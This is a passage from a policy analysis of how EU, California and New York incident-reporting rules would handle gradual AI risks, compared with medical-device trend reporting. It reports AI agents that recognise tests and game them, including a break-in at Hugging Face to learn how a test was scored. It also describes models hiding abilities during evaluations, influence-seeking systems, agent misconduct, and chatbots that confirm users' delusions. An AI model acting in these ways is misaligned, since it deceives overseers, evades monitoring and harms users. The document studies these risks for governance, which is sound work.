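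The Institute for Security and Technology lists strategic changes in behaviour during evaluations among the things AI systems can already do. To show that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, researchers would have to give the same tests to successive models. Even then, counting how often a model writes that it is being tested would give only a minimum, because it may recognise other tests without writing that it has. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model look safer. In July, OpenAI's agents knew they were being tested, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

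A test that becomes less informative harms nobody, so the EU definition does not cover it until a model that passed goes on to cause harm. Under SB 53, a model that recognises a test is not necessarily being deceptive. But if it deliberately hid a dangerous ability, a regulator could argue that the model had used a deceptive technique to subvert its developer's monitoring. Whether this counted as a reportable incident would depend partly on the test, because SB 53 exempts deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. The developer would also have to discover the deception, which is hardest when its tests have stopped working.

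### A society that pursues what it can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could lose control of their future. One begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. A police force can use trial and error to reduce reported crimes, but it is much harder to learn that way whether a policy will produce a society people would want to live in.

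Machine learning widens this gap because it can try enormous numbers of strategies for reaching a measurable goal. Institutions would use AI to improve measures such as profit, complaint counts or reported satisfaction, which would gradually diverge from what the institutions actually want. Police, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. As the economy became more complex, however, they would need AI to correct the measures too, and that AI would also be optimizing for something easy to measure. Christiano concludes that "there may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

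Christiano's other scenario concerns AI systems that seek influence. Developers select models that do well in training, and a model that seeks influence can gain it by doing well, because good results earn it more responsibility. Selecting for models that seem honest could make this worse by favoring those that are best at seeming so. Such systems would be useful for years. Then, during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, many might fail or stop cooperating at once, when people depended on them too heavily to recover. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such models. He is partly reassured that training changes models in small steps and may make them roughly well behaved before they are capable of this strategy.

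The failed-measures scenario would never be reportable in either jurisdiction, even though some of its consequences, such as suppressed complaints, might break the law. The AI systems would be meeting their targets, so nothing would have malfunctioned, and the people who might report the harm would be relying on figures that showed improvement. The scenario of influence-seeking systems would become reportable only at the end, when the failures caused deaths or enormous damage. By then, in Christiano's account, people could no longer correct the problem.

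### Small harms that lead to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to describe the accumulative kind, in which many AI systems cause limited disruptions in different parts of society. These disruptions spread between connected parts and amplify one another. For example, false information might unsettle a market, and automated traders might then push prices down further. Each shock leaves institutions less able to absorb the next, until a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes a collapse.

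Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals hack household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets and set off riots, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

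One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are far more interconnected, and cites the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that a collapse would be permanent, and the world recovered from much of that disruption. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but leaves open where to set the critical thresholds.

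The final cyberattack would be reportable. It could cause deaths, which would make it reportable in the EU, and in California it would probably count as a catastrophe if a frontier model had carried it out without meaningful human oversight. The developer would have up to 15 days to report the attack to an emergency agency, which would already be dealing with the blackout.

Some earlier stages could also be reportable in the EU. Discriminatory profiling might breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, and under the European Commission's draft interpretation it would be reportable if the interference with those rights was significant and large-scale. But each company would report only its own breach. A regulator would learn about a biased surveillance system from one company and perhaps about fraud from another, without learning that society as a whole was becoming more fragile.

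### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might never produce a dramatic event. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
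3. As AI takes over those roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Problems spread between systems. A company can use its wealth to change policy, for instance, and the new policy can make it wealthier.
6. If enough systems drift in this way, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

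To support the second step, Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. They also compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's "rentier" states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison suggests why a government might become less responsive, but an AI-run state might also not need people to staff its police and army, as even the harshest oil state still does.

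The argument depends heavily on the third step. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. The argument would be much weaker if there were still important work that only people could do, or that customers and voters insisted on giving to people.

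They expect people to notice at least part of what is happening, but doubt that noticing would be enough. A government could protect incomes by taxing AI profits and giving the money to everyone, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Countries that slowed down might also fall behind their rivals. The drift could continue even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

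Gradual disempowerment would never be reportable under the EU definition or SB 53. The EU definition requires an incident or malfunctioning, but here the systems work as intended. Elections might continue and courts stay open, so there might be no obvious breach of a fundamental right either. SB 53 covers loss of control "of a frontier model", and nobody would have lost control of any particular model.

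The developer may also be the wrong source of evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford basic necessities. It describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no single defining event. In its account, much of the risk management would happen downstream, after companies and governments have adopted AI. The evidence would then be in wage statistics and government budgets, which an AI company does not hold.

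### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect on individual users in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. An AI model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe on three scales:

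- reality distortion, which is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information;
- value judgement distortion, which is severe if the user systematically hands over moral decisions;
- action distortion, which is severe if the user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each exceeded one in 10,000. At that 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

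The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since many people would never return to the chat to express regret.

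The ratings are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of the validation cases, but on a four-level scale, Claude could rate a case "severe" that a human rated "moderate" and still be within one level. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise estimate. They also studied only one company's chatbot.

### Did disempowerment increase?

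Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

This rise comes from the feedback sample and includes moderate cases. Gomez and colleagues mention it immediately after the rate for severe cases, so readers could easily assume that severe cases had become more common in the 1.5 million conversations. Those conversations cover only eight days and cannot show a yearly trend.

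The rate may have risen because Claude became more willing to validate users, because users became more comfortable discussing personal problems, or because the mix of people who left feedback changed. For example, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, users will complain less about those mistakes, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. A change in topics cannot explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Signs of actual disempowerment increased in the summer of 2025 and then fell towards the end of the year.

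Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. A developer that trained its models to maximise approval might therefore encourage disempowering answers. This would resemble Christiano's account of a measure that stops serving its purpose. But in a separate experiment, selecting answers with one of Anthropic's standard preference models, which predict what people will like, did not greatly change how often answers were disempowering.

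None of this measures loss of control over AI, since Anthropic could still retrain or switch off the model and users could stop consulting it. Sharma and colleagues also say that society-wide disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. People with accurate beliefs could still lose their jobs and political influence, and a person could follow a chatbot's bad advice in a society that had its AI under control.

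### Signs of psychosis and mania

OpenAI's figure of about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and the Claude study's figure of 0.076% measure different things. OpenAI counts people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations in which the AI might distort someone's beliefs, and one person can have dozens of conversations. Comparison is harder still because Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's group more broadly, as users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

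A single percentage cannot show whether the problem is growing, and it may partly reflect people in crisis seeking out chatbots. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and many of those users described bereavement, abuse or illness. OpenAI's percentage also does not show that the company has lost control of its model, because a company may know exactly how its chatbot behaves and be able to change it while some of its users are seriously unwell.

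The EU's health criterion might apply if there was a reasonable likelihood that the chatbot had caused serious illness. The template for systemic-risk models, as act legal summarises it, covers serious harm to mental as well as physical health. But it is written for incidents that end. A provider must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that reported an ongoing problem could have to send updates for years.

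The rights limb might cover some of the conversations in the Claude study. The AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator could argue that a chatbot which repeatedly confirms a user's delusions breaches this ban, and that the ban protects fundamental rights. The company would reply that it did not intend to manipulate anyone and that users usually asked for the validation. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance does not address the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The guidance's proposed "large scale" condition may therefore not apply to these models, and a single breach might be enough to require a report.

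SB 53 would almost never cover either group, because psychological illness is probably not bodily injury. Even if a user died, a regulator would have to show that the company had lost control of the model, which would be hard if the chatbot was working much as its developer intended.

### The patterns compared

The table applies only the incident definitions. "Only at the end" means that a final harm could be reportable if the law covers that kind of harm.

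| Pattern | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | California's SB 53 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents openly break minor rules more often | Only at the end | Only at the end | Whether an act causes a listed harm |
| Agents deceive their developer more often | Only at the end | Arguably reportable | Whether the deception shows a greater catastrophic risk |
| Staff review less of the agents' work | Only at the end | Only at the end | Whether an unreviewed error causes a listed harm |
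| Models recognise tests but hide nothing | Only at the end | Only at the end | Whether a model that passed later causes a listed harm |
| Models hide abilities during tests | Only at the end | Arguably reportable | Whether the test was designed to elicit deception |
| Society pursues misleading measures (Christiano) | Never reportable | Never reportable | AI systems meet their targets |
| Influence-seeking systems fail together (Christiano) | Only at the end | Only at the end | The final failures cause mass harm |
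| Small harms lead to collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Arguably reportable | Only at the end | Whether earlier harms breach fundamental rights |
| Institutions stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Never reportable | Never reportable | No malfunction and no escaped model |
| Chatbots distort users' beliefs or decisions | Arguably reportable | Never reportable | Whether it breaches EU rights obligations or seriously harms health |
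| Users show signs of psychosis or mania | Arguably reportable | Never reportable | Whether the chatbot probably caused serious illness |

In the EU, only patterns that injure identifiable people or breach their rights might become reportable early. California's definition comes closest to requiring early reporting when a model deceives its developer. Neither law has an early trigger for a decline in human review.

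### Would serious events reveal the trend?

A gradual process may produce serious events, which could alert a regulator even without a trend trigger. Months of minor misconduct at OpenAI led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes earlier attacks on power grids, and Christiano expects occasional dramatic failures, such as an automated company that runs off with the money.

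Whether this warning comes in time depends on how many minor acts occur for each serious one, and nobody knows that ratio for AI agents. Suppose a company's agents perform 10 million tasks a month, and the share that involves misconduct rises steadily from one in 1,000 to one in 100 over a year. The agents would commit about 660,000 acts of misconduct that year. If one in 100,000 of those acts injures somebody, the company should expect six or seven injuries, and a regulator would almost certainly hear of the problem. If only one in a million does, there is about an even chance that nobody will be injured that year, even though the rate of misconduct has increased tenfold.

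Even the reports that are filed might not reveal the trend. SB 53 does not require them to include how often similar but harmless acts have occurred. Christiano adds that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade it to act. A company would have few incidents to report if it caught nearly all misconduct, but also if its models had learned to hide it.

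The objection is therefore strongest for misconduct by agents, which can injure someone at any time. It is weaker for human review, which can decline for years while the software works well. It does not apply to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI systems cause no malfunctions that a company could report.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers gradual scenarios unlikely to unfold as described. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as the main force in history and show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and organise. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, whatever the state of its accounts. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause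 major social conflict before the technology arrives, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

This is a serious criticism of any forecast that only extends present trends. It also suggests that strikes, protests and new laws would draw attention to the process. But Jedlička goes too far in saying that both works consider only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at length, although they expect competition and corporate influence to overcome it. The two sides disagree about how strong the resistance would be, and neither can settle the question with present evidence.

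Resistance also depends on people knowing what is happening. Workers know when they lose their jobs, but outsiders cannot see how much AI-written code a developer's staff still read. Jedlička's argument is therefore little reassurance about the patterns inside companies.

Another criticism is that a partial loss of control might not last long. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that it would be unstable, because people would use AI to repair the damage if they still had fairly trustworthy systems, and would soon lose nearly all control if they no longer had the power to do so. Christiano agreed that the period in which people could no longer steer society "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and suggested that about a year might separate the first serious failures from a takeover by force. If so, a regulator that compared figures once a year might get only one chance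 to notice. That is a reason to measure more often, but such a short period also limits what any trend trigger could achieve.

### Is disempowerment a loss of control?

A sceptic could accept everything in *Gradual Disempowerment* and still say that it describes something other than loss of control. Job losses and unresponsive governments are old political problems, and legislators can deal with them through other means, such as taxes and labour law. In this view, AI incident law should concern systems that people cannot correct or stop.

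Kulveit and colleagues use a broader idea of control that includes people's ability to influence the institutions that govern their lives. The two ideas overlap when people depend on AI so heavily that stopping it would do too much harm. A government might have the legal authority and the technical means to shut down the systems that run its hospitals, courts and tax offices. But if it no longer employed anyone who could do the work these systems do, that power would be of little use.

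The objection is a good reason not to use incident triggers for the whole process. An AI developer cannot report that citizens have lost influence over their government, and it would be unreasonable to fine one for failing to notice. The case is different when a developer's own staff can no longer correct the software its agents write, because that is a loss of control even in the narrow sense and the company holds most of the evidence. Under both laws, this could continue for years without the company having to file a report.

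## Do other duties in the same laws catch what the triggers miss?

Besides incident reporting, the AI Act and SB 53 impose duties that apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, and legislators could reasonably have relied on those duties to catch slow changes. A company that keeps assessing its models should notice a falling rate of human review long before anyone is hurt, and a regulator with the power to ask questions can ask them before any incident occurs.

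Other duties in the same laws can catch a gradual failure only if they require the company to measure the same thing repeatedly and compare it with a fixed baseline. They must also require someone to act on a bad result and ensure that the figures reach someone outside the company.

### Monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 comes closest to requiring companies to measure a trend. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. If a screening tool slowly became less accurate, its provider should therefore see the decline even if no patient had been harmed.

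Article 72 does not require the provider to send these monitoring results to a regulator. The Act defines the monitoring as a way to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so a provider should not simply file the results away. But Article 72 sets no threshold at which action becomes necessary.

Like Article 73, Article 72 will have little practical effect until December 2027. The original text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Even then, Article 72 will not cover a developer that uses AI agents to write its own software, because the Act does not list that as a high-risk use.

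### The Code of Practice's continuing duties

The main continuing duties for the most capable models are in the Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. They run short tests at points they choose in advance, monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Code lists the "level of human oversight" as a possible source of risk, so a signatory can't easily dismiss a decline in human review as irrelevant.

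For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers resemble a baseline, but the signatory must define them by what the model can do. Signatories may also use other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. A model can stay in the same tier if its abilities don't change, even if staff stop checking its work.

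The Model Report is more promising. Before releasing a model, a signatory must explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, the signatory has grounds to update the report, and it must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of its approval. A signatory could state, for example, that its explanation would no longer hold if staff reviewed fewer than 30% of agents' actions. This would work much like a trend trigger, with a fixed baseline and a duty to tell the regulator. But each signatory chooses its own conditions, and the Code doesn't require any of them to concern human review.

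Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable released models at least every six months. The reports compare test scores across versions of a model and describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. The AI Office should therefore see some trends in test results, but a company can describe how it uses its model without disclosing how much of the model's work people check.

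A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. Affordances are roughly what a model's setup and surroundings allow it to do. The Code lists human oversight under "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", so a regulator could argue that reducing oversight changes the model's affordances. The company could reply that oversight is one of the "other systemic risk sources", not an affordance.

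The Code is stronger on the duty to act. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the signatory must take measures before it continues to develop, sell or use the model. Because this duty can apply before risks become unacceptable, it suits gradual failures well, though each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Signatories must also reassess their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if their safeguards become materially less effective. The AI Office receives the framework and any updates to it, but does not automatically receive the assessment behind them.

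Reports of serious incidents under the Code must include any connected patterns the company has detected, such as total numbers of near misses. But the AI Office receives these patterns through this duty only after a serious incident. SB 53 has no equivalent duty. The Code also notes that evidence from before an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" unless companies record it in advance. OpenAI lost evidence this way when it wiped the agents' message board.

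The Code also addresses who inside a company should notice a problem. A signatory can meet its duty to allocate responsibilities by, among other things, assigning an executive who does not run research or products to monitor how the company manages risk. That executive might have connected the server outage at OpenAI with the message board. How companies should apply this part of the Code is still unsettled, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on it because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

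### What the Commission can demand

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a model provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. The Commission could use this power to request monthly figures on human review, and could fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

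The AI Office may also evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under *Article 92* of the Act, it can first discuss internal testing and safeguards with the company. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk under *Article 93*. Where necessary, it can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

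These powers are the EU's best answer to gradual failures because the Commission can use them before anyone suffers harm. But the Commission has to know what to ask, and it is unclear whether a company that never calculated its rate of review would have to work it out from old logs.

When the Commission published the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that at the AI Office it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended creating a foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff. Mätzler reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers. These give it more ways to learn what to ask about.

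### California's summaries and published frameworks

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may set "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office in writing.

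The law doesn't specify what an assessment must measure, or require each summary to report the same metrics as the last. It also limits assessments to catastrophic risk. A developer could assess the chance of a single large disaster each quarter, conclude it was still low, and never mention how much work its staff reviewed.

SB 53 gives the Office no express power to order changes if the summaries get worse. Only staff who need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. The provision in Counsel Stack that lets the Office share incident reports with other parts of government does not mention the summaries.

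The published frameworks may be more useful for catching gradual failures. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework.

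A developer's promises therefore have legal force. If a framework promised that staff would review at least 30% of agents' actions, that figure would be a fixed public baseline, unless the company had grounds to redact it. The company would break its framework if it reviewed less than 30%, and if it lowered the figure, it would probably have to explain why in public. But SB 53 doesn't require a figure, and the penalty for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to leave one out.

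### Whistleblowers

An employee may notice a decline that no document records. SB 53's whistleblower rules, as reproduced by AGORA, bar frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns with the Attorney General, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

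These rules cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher would probably qualify, but a programmer who reviews agents' code might not. California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations, would still protect programmers.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. A year-long decline in review that has caused no harm may not seem specific enough. The case would be much easier if the company had promised a minimum review rate in its framework, because the employee could then report falling below it as a violation.

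Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and share what employees report with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could bring a slow change to the attention of people with the authority to stop it. But the law protects employees who speak up without requiring anyone to do so.

### The annual reports, and New York's additions

California's Office of Emergency Services must begin producing annual reports on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Several years of reports might show whether these incidents are becoming more common. But the reports will cover only incidents that the Office has reviewed, so they would miss a gradual failure that had not caused an incident.

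The Attorney General must publish similar totals for whistleblowers' reports. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and companies the law covers. This duty does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident.

New York's law has the same framework duties and three-monthly summaries, with some useful differences. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, and the state may share the summaries with other government bodies. The state's annual report, due from 2028, must include any information the responsible office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any recommended changes to the law. The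 office could therefore report a general decline in human review, as long as it did not reveal trade secrets, and propose a new trigger.

The Department of Financial Services may be able to specify by rule what a detailed framework must contain. But New York's legislature removed the bill's whistleblower protections before it became law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither state requires independent audits, which could check a developer's account of its own oversight.

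Someone must also read the summaries closely enough to notice a change. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped lead the policy report that influenced SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). States could also pool what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

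### The duties compared

| Duty | Must the company measure a trend? | Is there a fixed baseline? | Must anyone act if the trend worsens? | Who sees the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 72 monitoring | Yes, in the performance of high-risk systems | Partly; the Act's requirements and documented performance | No set level | Mainly the provider |
| EU: Code of Practice | Partly; test scores across versions | Only for model capabilities, unless the company adds others | Yes, if risks are or will soon be unacceptable | AI Office |
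| EU: Articles 91 to 93 | Only if the Commission asks for figures | No | The Commission may request measures | Commission and AI Office |
| California: internal-use summaries | No | No | No | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: published frameworks | No | Only if the developer sets one | The developer must follow its framework or change it | The public, except for redactions |
| California: whistleblower rules | No | No | No | Whomever the employee tells; directors see internal reports |
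| California: annual incident report | No | No | No | Legislature and Governor |
| New York: summaries and annual report | No | No | No | The state's AI office and bodies it informs |

### When review falls from 40% to 5%

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and uses agents built on its best released model to write its own software. In January, its staff review 40% of the agents' actions. The share then falls by about a sixth each month, reaching 14% by the middle of the year and 5% by the end. Nobody has recorded any harm. A manager who compares each month only with the one before may see nothing alarming, even though the share has fallen by seven-eighths since January.

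Article 72 would not apply, and California's annual incident report would have nothing to include. Several other duties could reveal the decline, but only if someone chose to raise the subject. The developer might mention it in a Model Report or in its summaries for California and, once New York's law takes effect, for New York. An employee might report it, or the AI Office might ask about internal safeguards.

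Three routes could compel disclosure:

- **A request from the Commission.** If the Commission asked for the review figures under Article 91, the developer would have to supply them.
- **The Model Report.** If the developer had told the AI Office that the risks were acceptable because staff reviewed a large share of agents' actions, a fall to 5% would materially undermine that explanation. The developer would have to update its report. If its explanation relied on automated monitoring instead, it could argue that nothing important had changed.
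- **The published framework.** If the developer had promised a minimum rate of review and then lowered it, it would have to publish and justify the change, provided the change was material. If it broke the promise without changing the framework, it would risk a penalty, but SB 53 has no specific duty to announce the breach.

Under the present rules, a developer that promised no minimum rate of human review and based its Model Report on automated monitoring could probably let human review fall to 5% without telling any regulator, unless the Commission asked. One reason to leave companies this freedom is that a legal minimum could force staff to spend time on work that made nobody safer. But a company confident in its automated checks could still report the decline and explain why it was harmless.

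## How do other industries make a trend reportable?

EU law on medical devices already contains a trend trigger, a rule that makes a change in a measured rate or level reportable whether or not any single event is serious. Manufacturers of devices from sticking plasters to heart valves have had to follow it since 26 May 2021. Regulators of medicines and banks also deal with harm that builds up from small events, but some of their rules do not measure a trend.

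### Medical devices: a rise in minor incidents

Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires device manufacturers to report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and has led, or may lead, to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

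National authorities have been drafting guidance on this rule through the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee that the European Commission chairs. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (September 2025 draft) gives the example of adhesive patches that cause skin rashes. A single mild rash is not a serious incident, so the manufacturer does not report it. But if rashes become significantly more common than the manufacturer's own documents predict, the patches may no longer be worth the risk, and the manufacturer may have to file a trend report. An increase in severity can matter even if the number of incidents stays the same. In another example from the draft, an eye device that used to cause irritation begins to cause corneal abrasions.

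The manufacturer does not have to report expected side effects individually, even serious ones, if the product information describes them and the technical documentation states how often they occur. For these harms, the trend trigger replaces the incident trigger, and the same arrangement would suit a standing condition.

A sister regulation for diagnostic tests has a simpler rule. A significant increase in wrong results, compared with the manufacturer's stated performance, can be reportable without proof that anyone faces an unacceptable risk. The AI Act, by contrast, does not require a provider to report a drop in accuracy that has caused none of the listed harms.

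### Who sets the baseline and the method?

The manufacturer makes nearly every choice that determines whether an increase is reportable. The procedure runs as follows:

1. In its technical documentation, the manufacturer states how often and how severely it expects each type of event to occur. These figures are the baseline.
2. In its plan for monitoring the device after sale, it specifies a statistical method and an observation period.
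3. It collects events from around the world and compares them with its thresholds.
4. If they exceed a threshold, it looks for the likely cause and assesses whether the risk is still acceptable.
5. If the increase is reportable, it notifies the authorities in the countries where the events occurred, and sends a final report after it has dealt with the problem.

An authority may then make its own assessment and require further measures.

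MDCG refers manufacturers to technical standards but lets them choose the statistical technique that best fits their data. This makes sense because the same technique would hardly suit both a plaster that sells in the millions and an implant that surgeons use a few hundred times a year.

But this freedom also makes it easier to avoid a report. Article 88 does not define statistical significance, so one manufacturer might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and another only 0.1%. A manufacturer could also set its baseline too high. If it predicted 50 rashes per 1,000 patches when the true figure was 10, rashes could become four times as common and still be below the prediction. Article 88 also sets no deadline in days. Under the MDCG draft, manufacturers should not file until they have completed a preliminary analysis, which might take months.

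New kinds of incident create another difficulty, because a minor harm can become part of the baseline before any authority has heard of it. If a new kind of incident is not serious, the manufacturer analyses it and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. From then on, according to the draft, the event "becomes expected", and its frequency enters the documentation as part of the baseline. Some step like this is unavoidable, because nobody can measure a change without an initial figure.

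The main safeguard is that the manufacturer must write down its baseline and method in advance. An authority that suspects a missing report can check both against the events, though it will have less to check if the manufacturer relied on judgement instead of numbers. MDCG's draft *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024) called for quantitative data when assessing an increase, but the 2025 version also allows a qualitative assessment where appropriate. The change helps makers of rarely used devices, who may never have enough events for a statistical test.

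*Vigilance reporting requirements*, from the British medicines and medical devices regulator (MHRA), explains Great Britain's version of the rule, which counts serious incidents as well as minor ones. If patients with a particular stent in the neck artery have strokes more often, the manufacturer must report both each stroke and the increase. In the EU, Article 88 would require the manufacturer to report a rise in serious incidents only if they were expected side effects.

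The British rule also requires manufacturers to report the number of devices on the market and an estimate of how many people use them, but not until the MHRA has added these figures to its form. With them, an authority can tell whether incidents have increased because a device has become more dangerous or because more people are using it.

### How well does Article 88 work?

There is little public evidence either way. The EU planned to collect trend reports in a central database, but in September 2025 the database was still not fully functional, and manufacturers were sending their reports to national authorities. This makes it hard for outsiders to count the reports, and harder to learn how many led to a correction or how many trends manufacturers missed. MDCG also does not appear to have published a final version of the official guidance, more than five years after Article 88 began to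 apply.

The best indirect evidence is that the Commission wants to keep the rule. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is meant to reduce the burden on manufacturers, and it would relax several related duties. Manufacturers would get 30 days to report most serious incidents, up from 15. Makers of higher-risk devices would update their periodic safety reports every two years after the first update, instead of at least once a year.

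Yet the proposal would broaden Article 88 by deleting the condition that the risks must be unacceptable. An increase would be reportable if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The Commission evidently does not consider trend reporting a needless burden. The deletion would also remove a reason not to report, because a manufacturer that files a trend report today implies that its product may be unacceptably dangerous.

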